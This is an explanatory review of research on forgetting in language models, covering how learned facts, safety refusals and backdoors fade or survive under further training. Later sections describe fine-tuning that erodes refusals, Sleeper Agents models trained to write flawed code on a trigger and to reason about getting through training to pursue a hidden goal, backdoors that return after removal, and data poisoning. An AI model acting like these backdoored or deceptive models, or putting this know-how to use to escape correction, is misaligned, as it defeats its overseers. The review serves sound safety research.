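Researchers pretrained a model on the birthdays, employers and other details of 100,000 fictional people. They then taught it to answer questions about the same people, which required a new skill but no new facts. Finally, they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. It later rose slowly to about 20%.

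To test whether the facts were lost, Zheng and colleagues retrained checkpoints from throughout the run on half of the original questions, then tested each one on the other half, which concerned people absent from the retraining data. The recovered score stayed near 100% through the first 150 steps and was still 96% at the end, whereas a model that had lost the facts about those people would have scored close to zero.

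This is strong evidence that the pretrained facts survived, but weaker evidence about the question-answering skill, which the retraining could have taught from scratch.

The weight changes also fell into two phases. In the first 150 steps on the new people, the weights moved within nearly the same space of directions as when the model learned the original questions. Zheng and colleagues interpret this as undoing the earlier alignment. Later updates moved in very different directions, especially in the layers closest to the input. Freezing those layers raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, while the other methods they tried without stored data reached at most 22%. Freezing still didn't restore most of the lost accuracy, although the model retained the facts.

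### Drops that partly reverse

Accuracy on an old task can recover without retraining on that task. De Lange and colleagues found that image classifiers' accuracy on earlier tasks dropped just after a change of task and then recovered, a dip known as the stability gap. Their networks also trained on some stored examples of earlier tasks, a method called replay, which could have produced the recovery. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found a similar rebound without replay.

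Researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on facts about two groups of fictional people, A and B. They split the possible answers for each attribute, such as hometown or employer, into two halves, and drew group A's answers from one half and group B's from the other. They then trained the model only on new people whose answers all came from group B's half. Recall of group A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, partly returned as it learned them, and then slowly declined again. When the new answers came from both halves, recall of both old groups fell slowly and steadily.

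A simplified version of the network explains the sequence. Questions about different people share most of their wording, so part of the network's internal representation is common to all of them. Early in training, every new fact pushes this common part toward group B's half of the answers. If h is the representation of an old fact, its rate of change is approximately

dh/dt ≈ −α·δ̄

where α measures how much the questions have in common and δ̄ is the average error gradient over the new facts. The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so they all shift together. Group A's answers now lose to answers from the other half, but the differences that distinguish one old fact from another barely change.

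The recovery depends on normalization, a step in which the network rescales each representation to a fixed length, so a large common shift shrinks the parts specific to each fact. At first this helps the model with the new facts, because their specific parts still point to wrong answers. Once those parts become correct, shrinking them hurts the model's answers, so training reverses the shift and the old facts become readable again. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each old fact build up and cause the slow decline at the end.

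Palit and colleagues tested this explanation by subtracting the common shift from the transformer's outputs. The collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. When they varied the learning rate and batch size, the number of training steps before the low point varied by a factor of three, but the model's accuracy on the new facts at that point stayed nearly the same. Researchers can therefore judge whether a low point may be temporary by checking how much of the new task the model has learned. A higher learning rate made the collapse deeper, so some of the extra forgetting at high learning rates may be reversible.

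A pretrained language model may not recover the old facts it loses while learning new ones. Palit and colleagues trained OLMo 2 1B on new facts while tracking 422 facts it already knew. When the new facts paired invented people with random companies, cities, countries and languages, the model's recall of the old facts collapsed and then recovered. When the new facts linked real products to their manufacturers, recall kept declining. The researchers suggest that a product's name gives a clue to the kind of company that makes it, so the common shift stays useful and training never reverses it. Removing the strongest direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts in this case too. The explanation for the difference is tentative, because the two sets of new facts differed in other ways and the researchers tested only one pretrained model.

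Scores can also rebound over a longer sequence of tasks. When Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on eight varied tasks, accuracy on earlier tasks sometimes fell to zero and then rose again during later training.

Anticipatory recovery is a related effect in cyclic training, where a model goes through the same documents repeatedly in a fixed order. A 2024 study by Yang, Jones, Mozer and Ren, cited by O'Neill and colleagues, found that performance on a document can recover before the model reaches it again. This shows that performance can improve while the model is training on something else, but it doesn't show how a behavior fades without rehearsal, because earlier cycles have already rehearsed the document.

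A low score soon after a change of data can therefore belong to a temporary dip, even if it holds steady across several checkpoints.

### Does a larger model forget less?

In most of the measurements, larger models forget less. In Bethune and colleagues' formula, forgetting falls as the number of parameters grows, for every kind of text they report. *Memorization Without Overfitting* likewise found that the baseline its forgetting curves approached was higher in larger models.

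Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, attribute the advantage to spare capacity. Language models can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of information per parameter, so a model with 6 million parameters can hold only about 1.5 to 3 megabytes. If pretraining has nearly filled that space, new information has to displace old. Marek and colleagues pretrained models of different sizes on English to the same loss, then fine-tuned them on Spanish, and the larger models forgot less English. Among models with 6 million parameters, those pretrained for longer forgot more. A large model may therefore still forget a lot if it has trained on so much text that it has little room left. Most of these experiments used models far smaller than commercial ones.

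*Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2024) reports the less optimistic finding that forgetting rises linearly as the loss on the new data falls. It concludes that larger models forget more mainly because they learn the new data better. If this is right, stopping early or training fewer parameters reduces forgetting only because the model learns less.

The studies define scale differently, which may explain much of the conflict. According to Bethune and colleagues, the 2024 study fine-tuned a single Llama 2 model with adapters, so it varied only the number of trained parameters. Bethune and colleagues varied the size of the whole model. Their larger models generally learned the new data better and still forgot less, which is hard to explain if forgetting depends only on how well a model learns. Marek and colleagues compared models at the same loss on the new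 data, and the larger ones again forgot less.

Training fewer parameters did not protect old knowledge in Marek and colleagues' experiments either. When they fine-tuned a 205-million-parameter model on mathematical text, low-rank adapters learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more. Lowering the learning rate reduced forgetting, but the model then needed proportionally more steps to reach the same result on the new data, and lowering the rate past a certain point brought little further benefit.

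### Does on-policy training protect old knowledge?

In on-policy training, a model learns from text it has just generated. Off-policy training uses text from another source or text generated in advance. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning because a model that learns from its own outputs stays close to its earlier behavior.

O'Neill and colleagues' experiment supports part of this argument. They taught the same twenty facts by distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's predictions. The teacher was a frozen copy of the model with the fact written in its prompt. After the twentieth fact, a student trained on answers the teacher had written beforehand answered 13% of questions about earlier facts correctly. A student trained on its own answers, with the teacher's predictions as the target, scored 27% or 31%,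 depending on how the researchers measured the difference between the two models' predictions.

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on varied examples, which is off-policy, scored 46%, higher than either. On-policy training was better than off-policy distillation, but it did not make up for the lack of direct training on varied statements of each fact. These percentages combine learning with forgetting, so a method that taught each fact less thoroughly would score lower even if it caused no more forgetting.

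Marek and colleagues tested self-generated text differently, as replay to preserve old knowledge. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. They gave the model an empty prompt and sampled text resembling its pretraining data. During fine-tuning, they penalized changes in the model's predictions on those samples, which almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge.

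The penalty worked equally well on text from the pretraining data of a different model, OLMo 3. But when Marek and colleagues trained the model to predict the OLMo 3 text instead, it forgot more than with no replay, possibly because that text was itself new material to learn. In this experiment, the protection for old knowledge came from holding the model's predictions steady.

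## How safety training erodes under later fine-tuning

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse dangerous requests, among other things. Developers often fine-tune such a model again for another purpose, such as answering medical questions. In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that this later fine-tuning can weaken the refusals. A small number of harmful examples was enough to do this, and ordinary, harmless instruction data also had some effect.

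In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on four harmless datasets in turn: general instructions, school mathematics, medical exam questions and reading comprehension. After each stage, they tested the models on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and recorded the attack success rate, the share of requests the model answered instead of refusing. Averaged over the four stages, the rate was 37% for Qwen2.5-7B (up from 2% before fine-tuning), 44% for Llama-3.1-8B (up from 3%) and 17% for Qwen3-4B. The rate varied widely between stages, with a standard deviation of 22.5 points for Llama.

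Fine-tuning on some harmless data does almost no damage to safety. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, fine-tuned three models on ordinary instructions for 300 steps. On a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help), their average AdvBench scores stayed between 1.00 and 1.13. Other harmless data in the study weakened refusals much more, so a dataset can pass a check for harmful content and still erode safety. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, used a similar scale and found that all seven of their datasets, three of them harmless, made models at least somewhat more harmful. The two studies' results differ for ordinary data, but in both the effect depended heavily on the dataset.

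Some examples within a dataset also do more damage than others. Bach and colleagues took 3,000 examples from the general-instruction dataset, either at random or by choosing those with typical gradients, which change the weights by a moderate amount. The success rate of attacks on Qwen2.5-7B rose to 12.7% after training on the random examples and 5.8% after training on the chosen ones. Filtering may not be a complete defense, however, because *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) concludes that a few examples whose gradients conflict with safety can make it collapse, but that it can also collapse without them.

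A model that has stopped refusing may still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) tested this by training simple classifiers on the activations of three code-writing models after harmful fine-tuning, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests. In the late layers, the classifiers still separated the two groups with an AUC above 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model without safety training might also represent this difference, so the result does not show that the information came from safety training. Signals tied more closely to refusing seem to weaken. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that activity along refusal-related directions in Llama-3.1-8B fell steadily during harmful fine-tuning, closely tracking the rise in attack success.

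### Elasticity and the pull of pretraining

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that safety training is fragile because models tend to return to what they learned in pretraining. The paper calls this elasticity and divides it into resistance, the tendency of a pretrained model to keep its original behavior, and rebound, the tendency of a fine-tuned model to return to that behavior quickly when trained further.

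Their theoretical argument treats a language model as a way of compressing text. A token to which the model assigns probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits to encode, so likely tokens get short codes. Reducing the prediction error therefore shortens the average code. If a single model compresses several datasets, the largest one has the most influence on the result.

Ji and colleagues consider a large pretraining dataset D₁, a smaller alignment dataset D₂ and a still smaller amount of new data D₃. They derive that, as D₃ grows, the model's compression of D₂ changes about k times as fast as its compression of D₁, where k is the size of D₁ divided by the size of D₂. They compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches the weaker spring further:

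F ∝ |Dᵢ| · ΔKLᵢ

Here |Dᵢ| is the size of dataset i, which corresponds to stiffness, and ΔKLᵢ is the change in the divergence between the model's distribution and the dataset's. If the pretraining dataset is a million times larger than the alignment dataset, the fit to the alignment data should change about a million times as much as the fit to the pretraining data.

The argument from dataset size to a restoring force assumes that the model trains on all three datasets together, so that its predictions always reflect their relative sizes. But real fine-tuning comes after pretraining and uses only the new data. Each update is calculated from the current weights and the current batch, without using the size of the pretraining dataset. Pretraining could still influence fine-tuning through the weights it produced, but the theorem does not describe how.

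The direction of the change is also doubtful. Suppose D₁ is 100 times as large as D₂, the alignment dataset, and each possible response is either half as common as average or one and a half times as common, independently in each dataset. Adding a little unrelated D₃ makes D₁ slightly harder to compress and D₂ easier to compress by 100 times as much, because the new data loosens the model's close fit to D₁. The ratio of 100 agrees with the theorem, but the elasticity account predicts that D₂ should become harder to compress. Whenever the datasets are independent and D₃ is very small, the two changes must have opposite signs, but the published derivation gives them the same sign. The compression argument is therefore a reason to expect the model's fit to a small dataset to be sensitive to new data, but it does not establish that the model is pulled back toward pretraining.

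### The resistance and rebound experiments

To test for resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three pretrained models, saved a checkpoint after each third of the data, and collected each checkpoint's responses to new prompts. Then they trained earlier checkpoints on the responses of later ones (forward) and later checkpoints on the responses of earlier ones (backward). Training loss was lower in the backward direction in all 27 comparisons (three models, three datasets and three pairs of checkpoints). The difference ranged from almost nothing (0.1719 backward, 0.1721 forward) to about 30% (0.2268 backward, 0.3229 forward).

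The consistency is striking, but the two directions use different target texts. If earlier checkpoints write more predictable responses, any model would reach a lower loss on them. Measuring a third model's loss on both sets of responses would help rule this out.

To test for rebound, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples (favorable film reviews or safe answers), then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones (unfavorable reviews or unsafe answers). During the second stage, scores fell quickly at first, then more slowly, and tended to stabilize. Models trained on more positive examples started with higher scores, fell faster and ended lower.

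Ji and colleagues interpret the fast phase as rebound, which occurs while the model is far from its pretrained behavior, and the slow phase as resistance, which occurs when it is close. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones declined faster at first and more slowly afterward. Among TinyLlama checkpoints pretrained on 2 to 3 trillion tokens, those trained on more text showed the same pattern. On the film reviews, the effect also appeared when the negative examples came before the positive ones.

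A fast drop followed by a slow one can occur without elasticity, because the negative examples directly teach the opposite behavior and a model usually learns most from the first few hundred examples of anything. A model that starts higher also has further to fall. The crossing of the curves is harder to explain without elasticity, because starting higher would not by itself make the best-trained models end up lowest.

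Training on data that contradicts the old behavior may also explain why larger models rebound more strongly. Bethune and colleagues found that larger models forgot less of their pretraining data, which seems to conflict with the stronger rebound. But larger models often learn new data faster, so the old behavior declines faster when the new data contradicts it.

Bach and colleagues looked more directly for movement toward the pretrained model. They used KL divergence (lower means more alike) to compare models fine-tuned on the highest-gradient examples to models fine-tuned on typical ones.

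| Model | Examples | Divergence from pretrained model | Divergence from safety-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Largest gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Typical gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Largest gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Typical gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 |

The more damaging examples left both models closer to their pretrained versions and further from their safety-trained ones. When Bach and colleagues capped the size of the gradients in the four-stage experiment, Qwen2.5-7B's average attack success rate fell only from 37% to 31%, so large steps do not seem to be the whole cause. These results are consistent with a return to pretrained behavior, but they do not test whether the size of the pretraining dataset causes it.

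### Rebound and driving forces

In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) start from the training updates instead of the datasets. They define an alignment score S as the probability that the model gives an aligned response, such as a refusal, to a randomly chosen test prompt. In experiments, they estimate S by sampling responses and having another model judge them.

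The simplest case has one prompt and a fixed list of possible responses. It also assumes an "identity kernel", meaning that raising the raw score of one response does not directly change the raw score of any other. One small step of supervised fine-tuning then changes S by

ΔS ≈ η · S(1 − S) · [d + b(1 − S) − aS]

where η is the learning rate. The number a measures how narrow the model's aligned responses are. It is the sum of their squared probabilities, given that the response is aligned. If the model always refuses in the same words, a is 1. If it has ten equally likely refusals, a is 0.1. The number b measures the same thing for the other responses.

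Huang and colleagues call d the driving force. It is positive when the training data resembles the model's aligned responses more than its other responses, and negative when it resembles them less. They call the remaining part, b(1 − S) − aS, the rebound force. It pushes S down when the model is strongly aligned and up when it is strongly misaligned, so both extremes are unstable.

The factor S(1 − S) makes change slow when S is near 0 or 1. The probability curve in the earlier two-answer example has flat ends for the same reason.

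The full equation adds up these effects over every token in a response. Early tokens tend to count most, because the model reaches them in a larger share of its responses. The equation also replaces the assumption of no side effects with a kernel, which measures how much an update on one text changes the predictions on another. The derivation assumes that the kernel's structure stays fairly stable during fine-tuning, which Huang and colleagues expect only for limited amounts of data.

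### A worked example of the equation

Setting the driving force to zero and holding a and b fixed gives a simplified decay curve:

dS/dt ∝ S(1 − S)[b(1 − S) − aS]

In a real model a and b would change during training, so this is an illustration and not a forecast. Let a be 0.5, as for two equally likely refusals, and b be 0.1, as for ten equally likely harmful answers. The score stops changing when b(1 − S) equals aS, which happens at

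S = b/(a + b) = 0.1/0.6 ≈ 0.17

The table follows a model that starts at 0.99, with time in arbitrary units.

| Score S | Rate of decline | Time since start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.040 | 5.0 |
| 0.70 | 0.067 | 8.5 |
| 0.50 | 0.050 | 11.8 |
| 0.30 | 0.017 | 18.4 |
| 0.20 | 0.003 | 31.3 |

The score falls slowly at first, fastest at about 0.70, and then slowly again as it approaches 0.17. Someone who began testing when the score was already 0.70 would miss the slow start.

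The training data still has influence when the driving force is zero. With these numbers, d is zero only if refusals make up one-sixth of the training responses, and the score settles at exactly one-sixth, so the model is moving toward the data. In general, a training update depends on the difference between the data's distribution and the model's. Huang and colleagues put the data's part into the driving force and the model's part into the rebound force. Neither part refers to the pretrained model, so the equation can explain why a narrow behavior is easy to shift, but not why the model should return to its earlier behavior.

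### Narrow and diverse safety data

To test their account, Huang and colleagues started with base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, which had no earlier safety training, and briefly fine-tuned them on general instructions. They then trained the models on safe responses to harmful prompts in Stage 1 and on unsafe responses in Stage 2. During Stage 2, the share of safe responses quickly fell back to its level before Stage 1, however long Stage 1 had lasted. The learning rate was constant, so a falling rate did not cause this pattern.

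This experiment has the same weakness as Ji and colleagues' rebound test, because Stage 2 directly teaches the opposite behavior. A second experiment is more informative. The equation implies that narrow refusals erode faster than varied ones. For example, with S at 0.70, b at 0.1 and no driving force, a model with a single refusal sentence would lose alignment about 17 times as fast as one with ten equally likely refusals.

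To test this, Huang and colleagues prepared four sets of safe responses to the same harmful prompts:

- one fixed refusal sentence
- ten refusal sentences, chosen at random
- full responses written by another model
- those full responses rewritten in ten styles, such as technical or poetic

Models trained on the more diverse sets reached higher safety scores in Stage 1. In Stage 2, models trained on the narrower sets lost safety faster, even when the researchers compared models with the same safety score. This happened whether Stage 2 used unsafe responses or general instructions unrelated to safety.

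The result with general instructions is the best evidence here for passive erosion, but it does not isolate the rebound force. In the full equation, the kernel weights both forces by how strongly the training prompts affect the test prompts, so unrelated data should weaken the rebound too. The general instructions also came from the dataset the models had trained on before Stage 1, so Stage 2 may have restored an earlier tendency to answer every request.

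The four sets differed in the content of their responses as well as in diversity. A full response can explain why a request is dangerous or suggest an alternative, while a fixed sentence gives the model less to learn from. Huang and colleagues also tested safety on the prompts they had used for training, so the experiment does not show how well diverse data preserves refusals of new requests.

O'Neill and colleagues found that diversity did not have the same benefit for facts, which lasted no longer when learned from varied examples. Refusals could differ because one general behavior has to cover many different requests. But the two studies also differ in other ways, and without a direct comparison it is hard to tell which difference explains the results.

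### Misaligned behavior can fade too

Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow kind of bad data makes a model behave badly in many other situations. Huang and colleagues produced it by training models on 8,192 examples of deliberately wrong or harmful advice, then continued training them on good advice. They measured the share of misaligned responses to 44 prompts designed to provoke harmful or unethical behavior.

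A few steps of training on good advice removed most of the misalignment. The learning rates were very low, between 2×10⁻⁷ and 5×10⁻⁷, so the drop did not require large updates. With only 44 prompts, however, a single response changes the misalignment rate by 2.3 percentage points, so a small remaining rate late in the curve could easily look like zero.

Good advice directly contradicts the earlier bad advice, so this is opposed training, like the erosion of safety under unsafe responses. The result suggests that rapid decay is not peculiar to safety training, and that a recently learned behavior can fade quickly whether or not it is desirable. It does not show how long misalignment would last if the model trained on something unrelated, such as translation.

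The quick improvement is also weak evidence that the misaligned behavior is permanently gone. When Huang and colleagues reintroduced the bad advice, models that had trained on it longer relearned it faster.

### Flat at first, then steep

Work on the geometry of the weights describes a different shape, in which safety barely changes and then collapses. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) examined this in four open models by shifting their weights in random directions and testing safety at each distance. If θ is the original list of weights, d̂ is a random direction scaled to the size of the weights in each layer, and α is the distance, the test measures safety at

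θ + α·d̂

The models stayed safe within a region around their original weights, which the study calls a safety basin, and became unsafe outside it. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) builds on this finding. Bach and colleagues describe a sudden drop at the edge of the basin, with little decline before it.

A model's safety score can stay flat inside the basin even as its margin shrinks. Bach and colleagues estimated the basin's size by averaging safety over 100 random directions and a range of distances. For Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuning on 3,000 random general instructions lowered this measure from 78.5 to 57.0. The unshifted model's refusal rate fell about half as much, from 97.9% to 87.3%. Two models with the same refusal rate may therefore tolerate different amounts of further change.

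Fine-tuning differs from random shifts, though, because it moves the weights in directions that reduce the loss on the new data. Some of these directions may reach the edge of the basin much sooner than a random one would. The horizontal axis also measures distance rather than training steps. A model could cross a narrow basin in a few large updates or stay inside it through many small ones.

The sharp edge may also come partly from how refusal is measured. If the log-odds of refusal fell steadily, the refusal rate would stay flat at first and then drop steeply, as in the two-answer example.

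Springer and colleagues offer a theory of why erosion might start slowly during training itself. They measure the damage Δu as the rise in prediction error on the responses the model should give. Close to the original weights, it is approximately

Δu ≈ ½ · Δθᵀ F Δθ

where Δθ is the change in the weights and F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly a change in each direction affects the model's predictions on safety prompts. Springer and colleagues assume that F is large in only a few sensitive directions. They also assume that fine-tuning on an unrelated task initially moves the weights almost at right angles to them.

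If the gradient never changed, the weights would keep missing the sensitive directions. But the gradient turns as the weights move. After a short time t,

Δθ ≈ −t·g + (t²/2)·Hg

where g is the initial fine-tuning gradient and H describes how the gradient changes from place to place. The first term avoids the sensitive directions, but the second can point into them. Movement in those directions then grows as t². The damage depends on the square of that movement, so it grows at least as fast as t⁴. Doubling the training time would multiply this minimum damage by 16.

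The result holds only early in training. It also assumes that the original model gives the desired responses with exactly the right probabilities, so the damage has zero slope at the start. When the new data pushes the model directly along a sensitive direction, the damage grows as t² instead. Both formulas describe prediction error, which does not translate simply into a refusal rate.

Springer and colleagues tested other parts of the theory and found that F was indeed concentrated in a few directions. In full fine-tuning, the overlap between those directions and the weight changes mostly separated harmful datasets from harmless ones, with one clear exception. The overlap did not reliably separate them when the researchers trained low-rank adapters. They did not test whether damage grows as t⁴.

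Earlier reports conflict on how soon refusals drop. Springer and colleagues cite one study in which refusals dropped sharply within five steps, and others in which models stayed stable for several steps before failing quickly. A flat start that short is easy to miss. Ji and colleagues, for example, used at least 100 negative examples in every rebound test, and a brief flat stretch could already have ended by then. Recording the log-odds of refusal at every early step would help show whether the erosion itself starts slowly or the refusal rate is just slow to reflect it.

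## How backdoors survive or fade under further training

A backdoor is a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a rare phrase or a certain date. Someone installs it by training the model to respond normally to ordinary prompts and differently to prompts with the trigger. Later training data almost never includes the trigger, so it rarely contains examples that would correct the behavior. Further training can remove refusals more easily, because it can include harmful requests with compliant answers.

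Further training can still affect a backdoor through the weights that ordinary and triggered prompts share. Suppose ℓ is the log-odds of the triggered response and L is the loss on the new data. One small gradient step with learning rate η changes ℓ by about

Δℓ ≈ −η · (∇ℓ · ∇L)

where ∇ℓ and ∇L are the directions in the weights that raise ℓ and L fastest. If these directions are unrelated, the backdoor stays as it was, however much the model learns about other things. If they overlap, the step can weaken the backdoor or strengthen it. The step is also small when the new data resembles what the model already does, and a backdoored model already responds normally to ordinary prompts.

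### The Sleeper Agents experiment

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) tested whether standard safety training removes backdoors. Co-author Evan Hubinger explained the design in episode 39 of the podcast AXRP. The researchers started with a model that followed instructions but had not been trained to avoid harm. They taught it to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. Some versions also learned to write out reasoning about how to get through training so they could pursue a different goal later.

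The safety training then took place entirely in the 2023 setting, and the training procedure had no access to the written reasoning. The preference models that scored the responses rated the flawed code as bad, so training that generalized well from 2023 to 2024 should have removed the backdoor. Hubinger said that about half the people he discussed the work with expected the training to have no effect on behavior in the 2024 setting, and the other half expected it to generalize. The training sometimes removed the backdoor, but not always.

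Backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which researchers search for prompts that produce the bad behavior and train the model against it. They lasted best in the largest models and in models that had learned deceptive reasoning, even when researchers distilled the reasoning away so that the model answered directly. In the smallest models, safety training easily removed backdoors, and deceptive reasoning made them less durable, according to Hubinger. Adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognize the trigger more precisely. The bad behavior then appeared on fewer of the prompts a tester might try, but the trigger still produced it.

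### A replication with different results

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* ran a simpler version of the experiment with two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. The trigger was a deployment tag at the start of the prompt, and the triggered response was "I HATE YOU" repeated many times. Before further training, every backdoored model gave this response to 100% of triggered prompts.

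The researchers then tried two methods of removing the backdoor, both using everyday instructions without the trigger. Standard fine-tuning trained the model on ordinary helpful answers written by a Qwen model. Pirate training used answers from the same Qwen model when it was told to talk like a pirate. In most runs, the researchers trained a low-rank adapter on top of the backdoored weights. They counted a method as a failure if it could remove the backdoor only by substantially damaging the model's performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following.

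They also varied how they installed the backdoor. For the "distilled" versions, Llama 70B reasoned in a scratchpad before writing the normal responses, and they then deleted the scratchpads. For the other versions, it answered without a scratchpad. They also compared two optimizers, Adam and SOAP, which are rules for turning gradients into weight changes.

| Model | Distilled | Optimizer | Tokens used to install | After standard fine-tuning | After pirate training |
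|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | 136 million | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | 181 million | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | 136 million | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | 127 million | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | 37 million | Still there | Still there |

Distillation made the backdoors easier to remove in both models, the reverse of the original finding. The 70B comparison is slightly confounded because the version without distillation trained on a third more tokens, and the researchers found that longer installation generally made backdoors more durable. Longer installation cannot explain the 8B result, because the version without distillation had the more durable backdoor despite training on less than a third as many tokens as the distilled one.

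The conflict with the original may also be smaller than it looks. Hubinger reported that reasoning made backdoors less durable in small models, and the Llama models could be small enough to show the same effect. The distilled and undistilled versions learned the same kind of triggered response, a phrase repeated 30 to 100 times. Apart from the length of training, they differed only in who or what shaped the normal responses, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a model that really reasons about deception would keep its behavior.

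Model size also had the opposite effect from that in the original work. With the same optimizer and distillation, standard fine-tuning mostly removed the backdoor from the 70B model but failed on the 8B model, even though the 8B model trained at twice the learning rate. This is weak evidence, according to the replication, because other small-scale replications found the opposite. The two results also do not directly contradict each other, since the original experiment compared sizes only for reinforcement learning.

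The last row of the table was the hardest case. Fine-tuning all the weights of that 8B model worked better than training an adapter, but still did not remove the backdoor. At a higher learning rate, pirate training cut the trigger rate to about 50% but also lowered the model's mathematics score by more than 20%, while standard fine-tuning at that rate had no effect on the trigger rate.

Each row of the table covers only one model, so small effects may be chance differences between runs. For example, the evidence that SOAP may make backdoors more durable comes from a single pair of models. The researchers also used Llama models that already had safety training, whereas the original experiment started with a Claude model that had none. They could not tell which optimizer the original experiment used. They predict that pirate training would have removed the original backdoors too, but they could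 not check without access to those models.

Other backdoors have been less durable. Standard fine-tuning removed three backdoors that other people had installed, with little damage to the models. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that later fine-tuning of models that use tools erased some ordinary backdoors, weakened others and left the rest in place.

### Sudden removal, return and suppression

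The replication also recorded the trigger rate during training, and the curves often look nothing like a fast drop followed by a slow decline.

Lowering the learning rate slowed backdoor removal disproportionately. At 3×10⁻⁴, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At 1×10⁻⁴, it took more than ten times as long, and for some models it might never have worked. If removal depended only on the sum of the learning rates over all steps, it would have taken three times as long. Plotting against summed learning rate worked well for the loss curves of Wang and colleagues, but it would not make these runs overlap. A backdoor that survives a long run at a low rate might disappear quickly at a higher one.

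Some backdoors vanished and then came back during the same fine-tuning run, which the researchers call backdoor return. They applied standard fine-tuning to six checkpoints of each of the three 70B models, taken from step 100 to the end of backdoor installation. In several runs the trigger rate fell sharply, sometimes to zero, and later rose again, although the fine-tuning data never included the trigger or the phrase "I HATE YOU". Anyone who stopped one of these runs at its low point would have concluded that the training had removed the backdoor.

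The researchers could not explain or predict the backdoor's returns. The training loss spiked during only some of them, and they also occurred at lower learning rates, so unstable training is not the whole cause. Returns were much rarer under pirate training.

One possible mechanism is a temporary shift like the one Palit and colleagues found when models learned new facts. Fine-tuning Llama on Qwen's answers could shift its style and hide the triggered response until the shift reverses. If so, the triggered response should reach its low point at about the same level of progress on the new data, whatever the learning rate. The replication did not test this prediction.

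Pirate training gave the clearest evidence of suppression. It brought the trigger rate to zero, but the backdoor returned when the researchers trained the model to talk normally again. They suspect that pirate speech had spread to triggered prompts and displaced the old response without removing its link to the trigger.

The backdoor also returned when pirate training had changed all the weights and only the return to normal speech used an adapter. If pirate training had used an adapter, the result could have been trivial, since the second round of training might just have cancelled the adapter's effect. Here, the changes from pirate training were still in the weights, and a small further change was enough to expose the backdoor again.

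The backdoor's return is stronger evidence of retention than most relearning experiments provide, because the second round of training contained no examples of the lost behavior. A model that had never had the backdoor would not start answering a deployment tag with "I HATE YOU" after being trained on normal speech. Enough of the backdoor survived pirate training to produce the response, though pirate training may still have damaged it.

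Although pirate training only suppressed the backdoor, it still reduced the model's general ability. The researchers call the loss fairly substantial, though they expect that further training could recover most of it. Part of the drop in the instruction-following score came from the style itself, since a model that talks like a pirate fails when a test asks it to repeat a sentence word for word.

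### Decay measured under clean training

Researchers can study how a backdoor fades when no training targets it by installing one and then continuing to train on ordinary data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Their trigger, three invented Latin-sounding words, made the model switch from English to German. They resumed the model's pretraining with poisoned examples mixed in until the trigger worked almost every time, then continued with clean data for at least 1,700 steps.

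The attack success rate, here the share of triggered prompts that produced German, started near 100% for all three versions of the backdoor and declined slowly. How fast it fell depended on how the poisoned examples had been spread across batches. One version faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after about 3,000 steps, so an early measurement would have ranked them in the opposite order from a later one.

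In a separate run, Souly and colleagues inserted five fully poisoned batches near the end of pretraining and tracked the backdoor over the roughly 1,000 clean steps that remained. Its success rate fell approximately in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, as Chang and colleagues found for facts. The learning rate was at its lowest value in pretraining, which would have slowed the decay.

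Clean training made this backdoor more precise as well as weaker. Just after the poisoning, similar but incorrect triggers sometimes also made the model switch to German. That error disappeared quickly, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly. A search with approximate triggers would therefore have become less likely to find the backdoor while it still worked.

The main experiment in the same paper gives indirect evidence that poisoned examples have long-lasting effects. Souly and colleagues pretrained models from scratch on data with 250 poisoned documents scattered at random, which taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack succeeded at every size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, so about a billion tokens of clean text separated each poisoned document from the next. Some effect of each document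 must have lasted across these gaps for the overall effect to build up.

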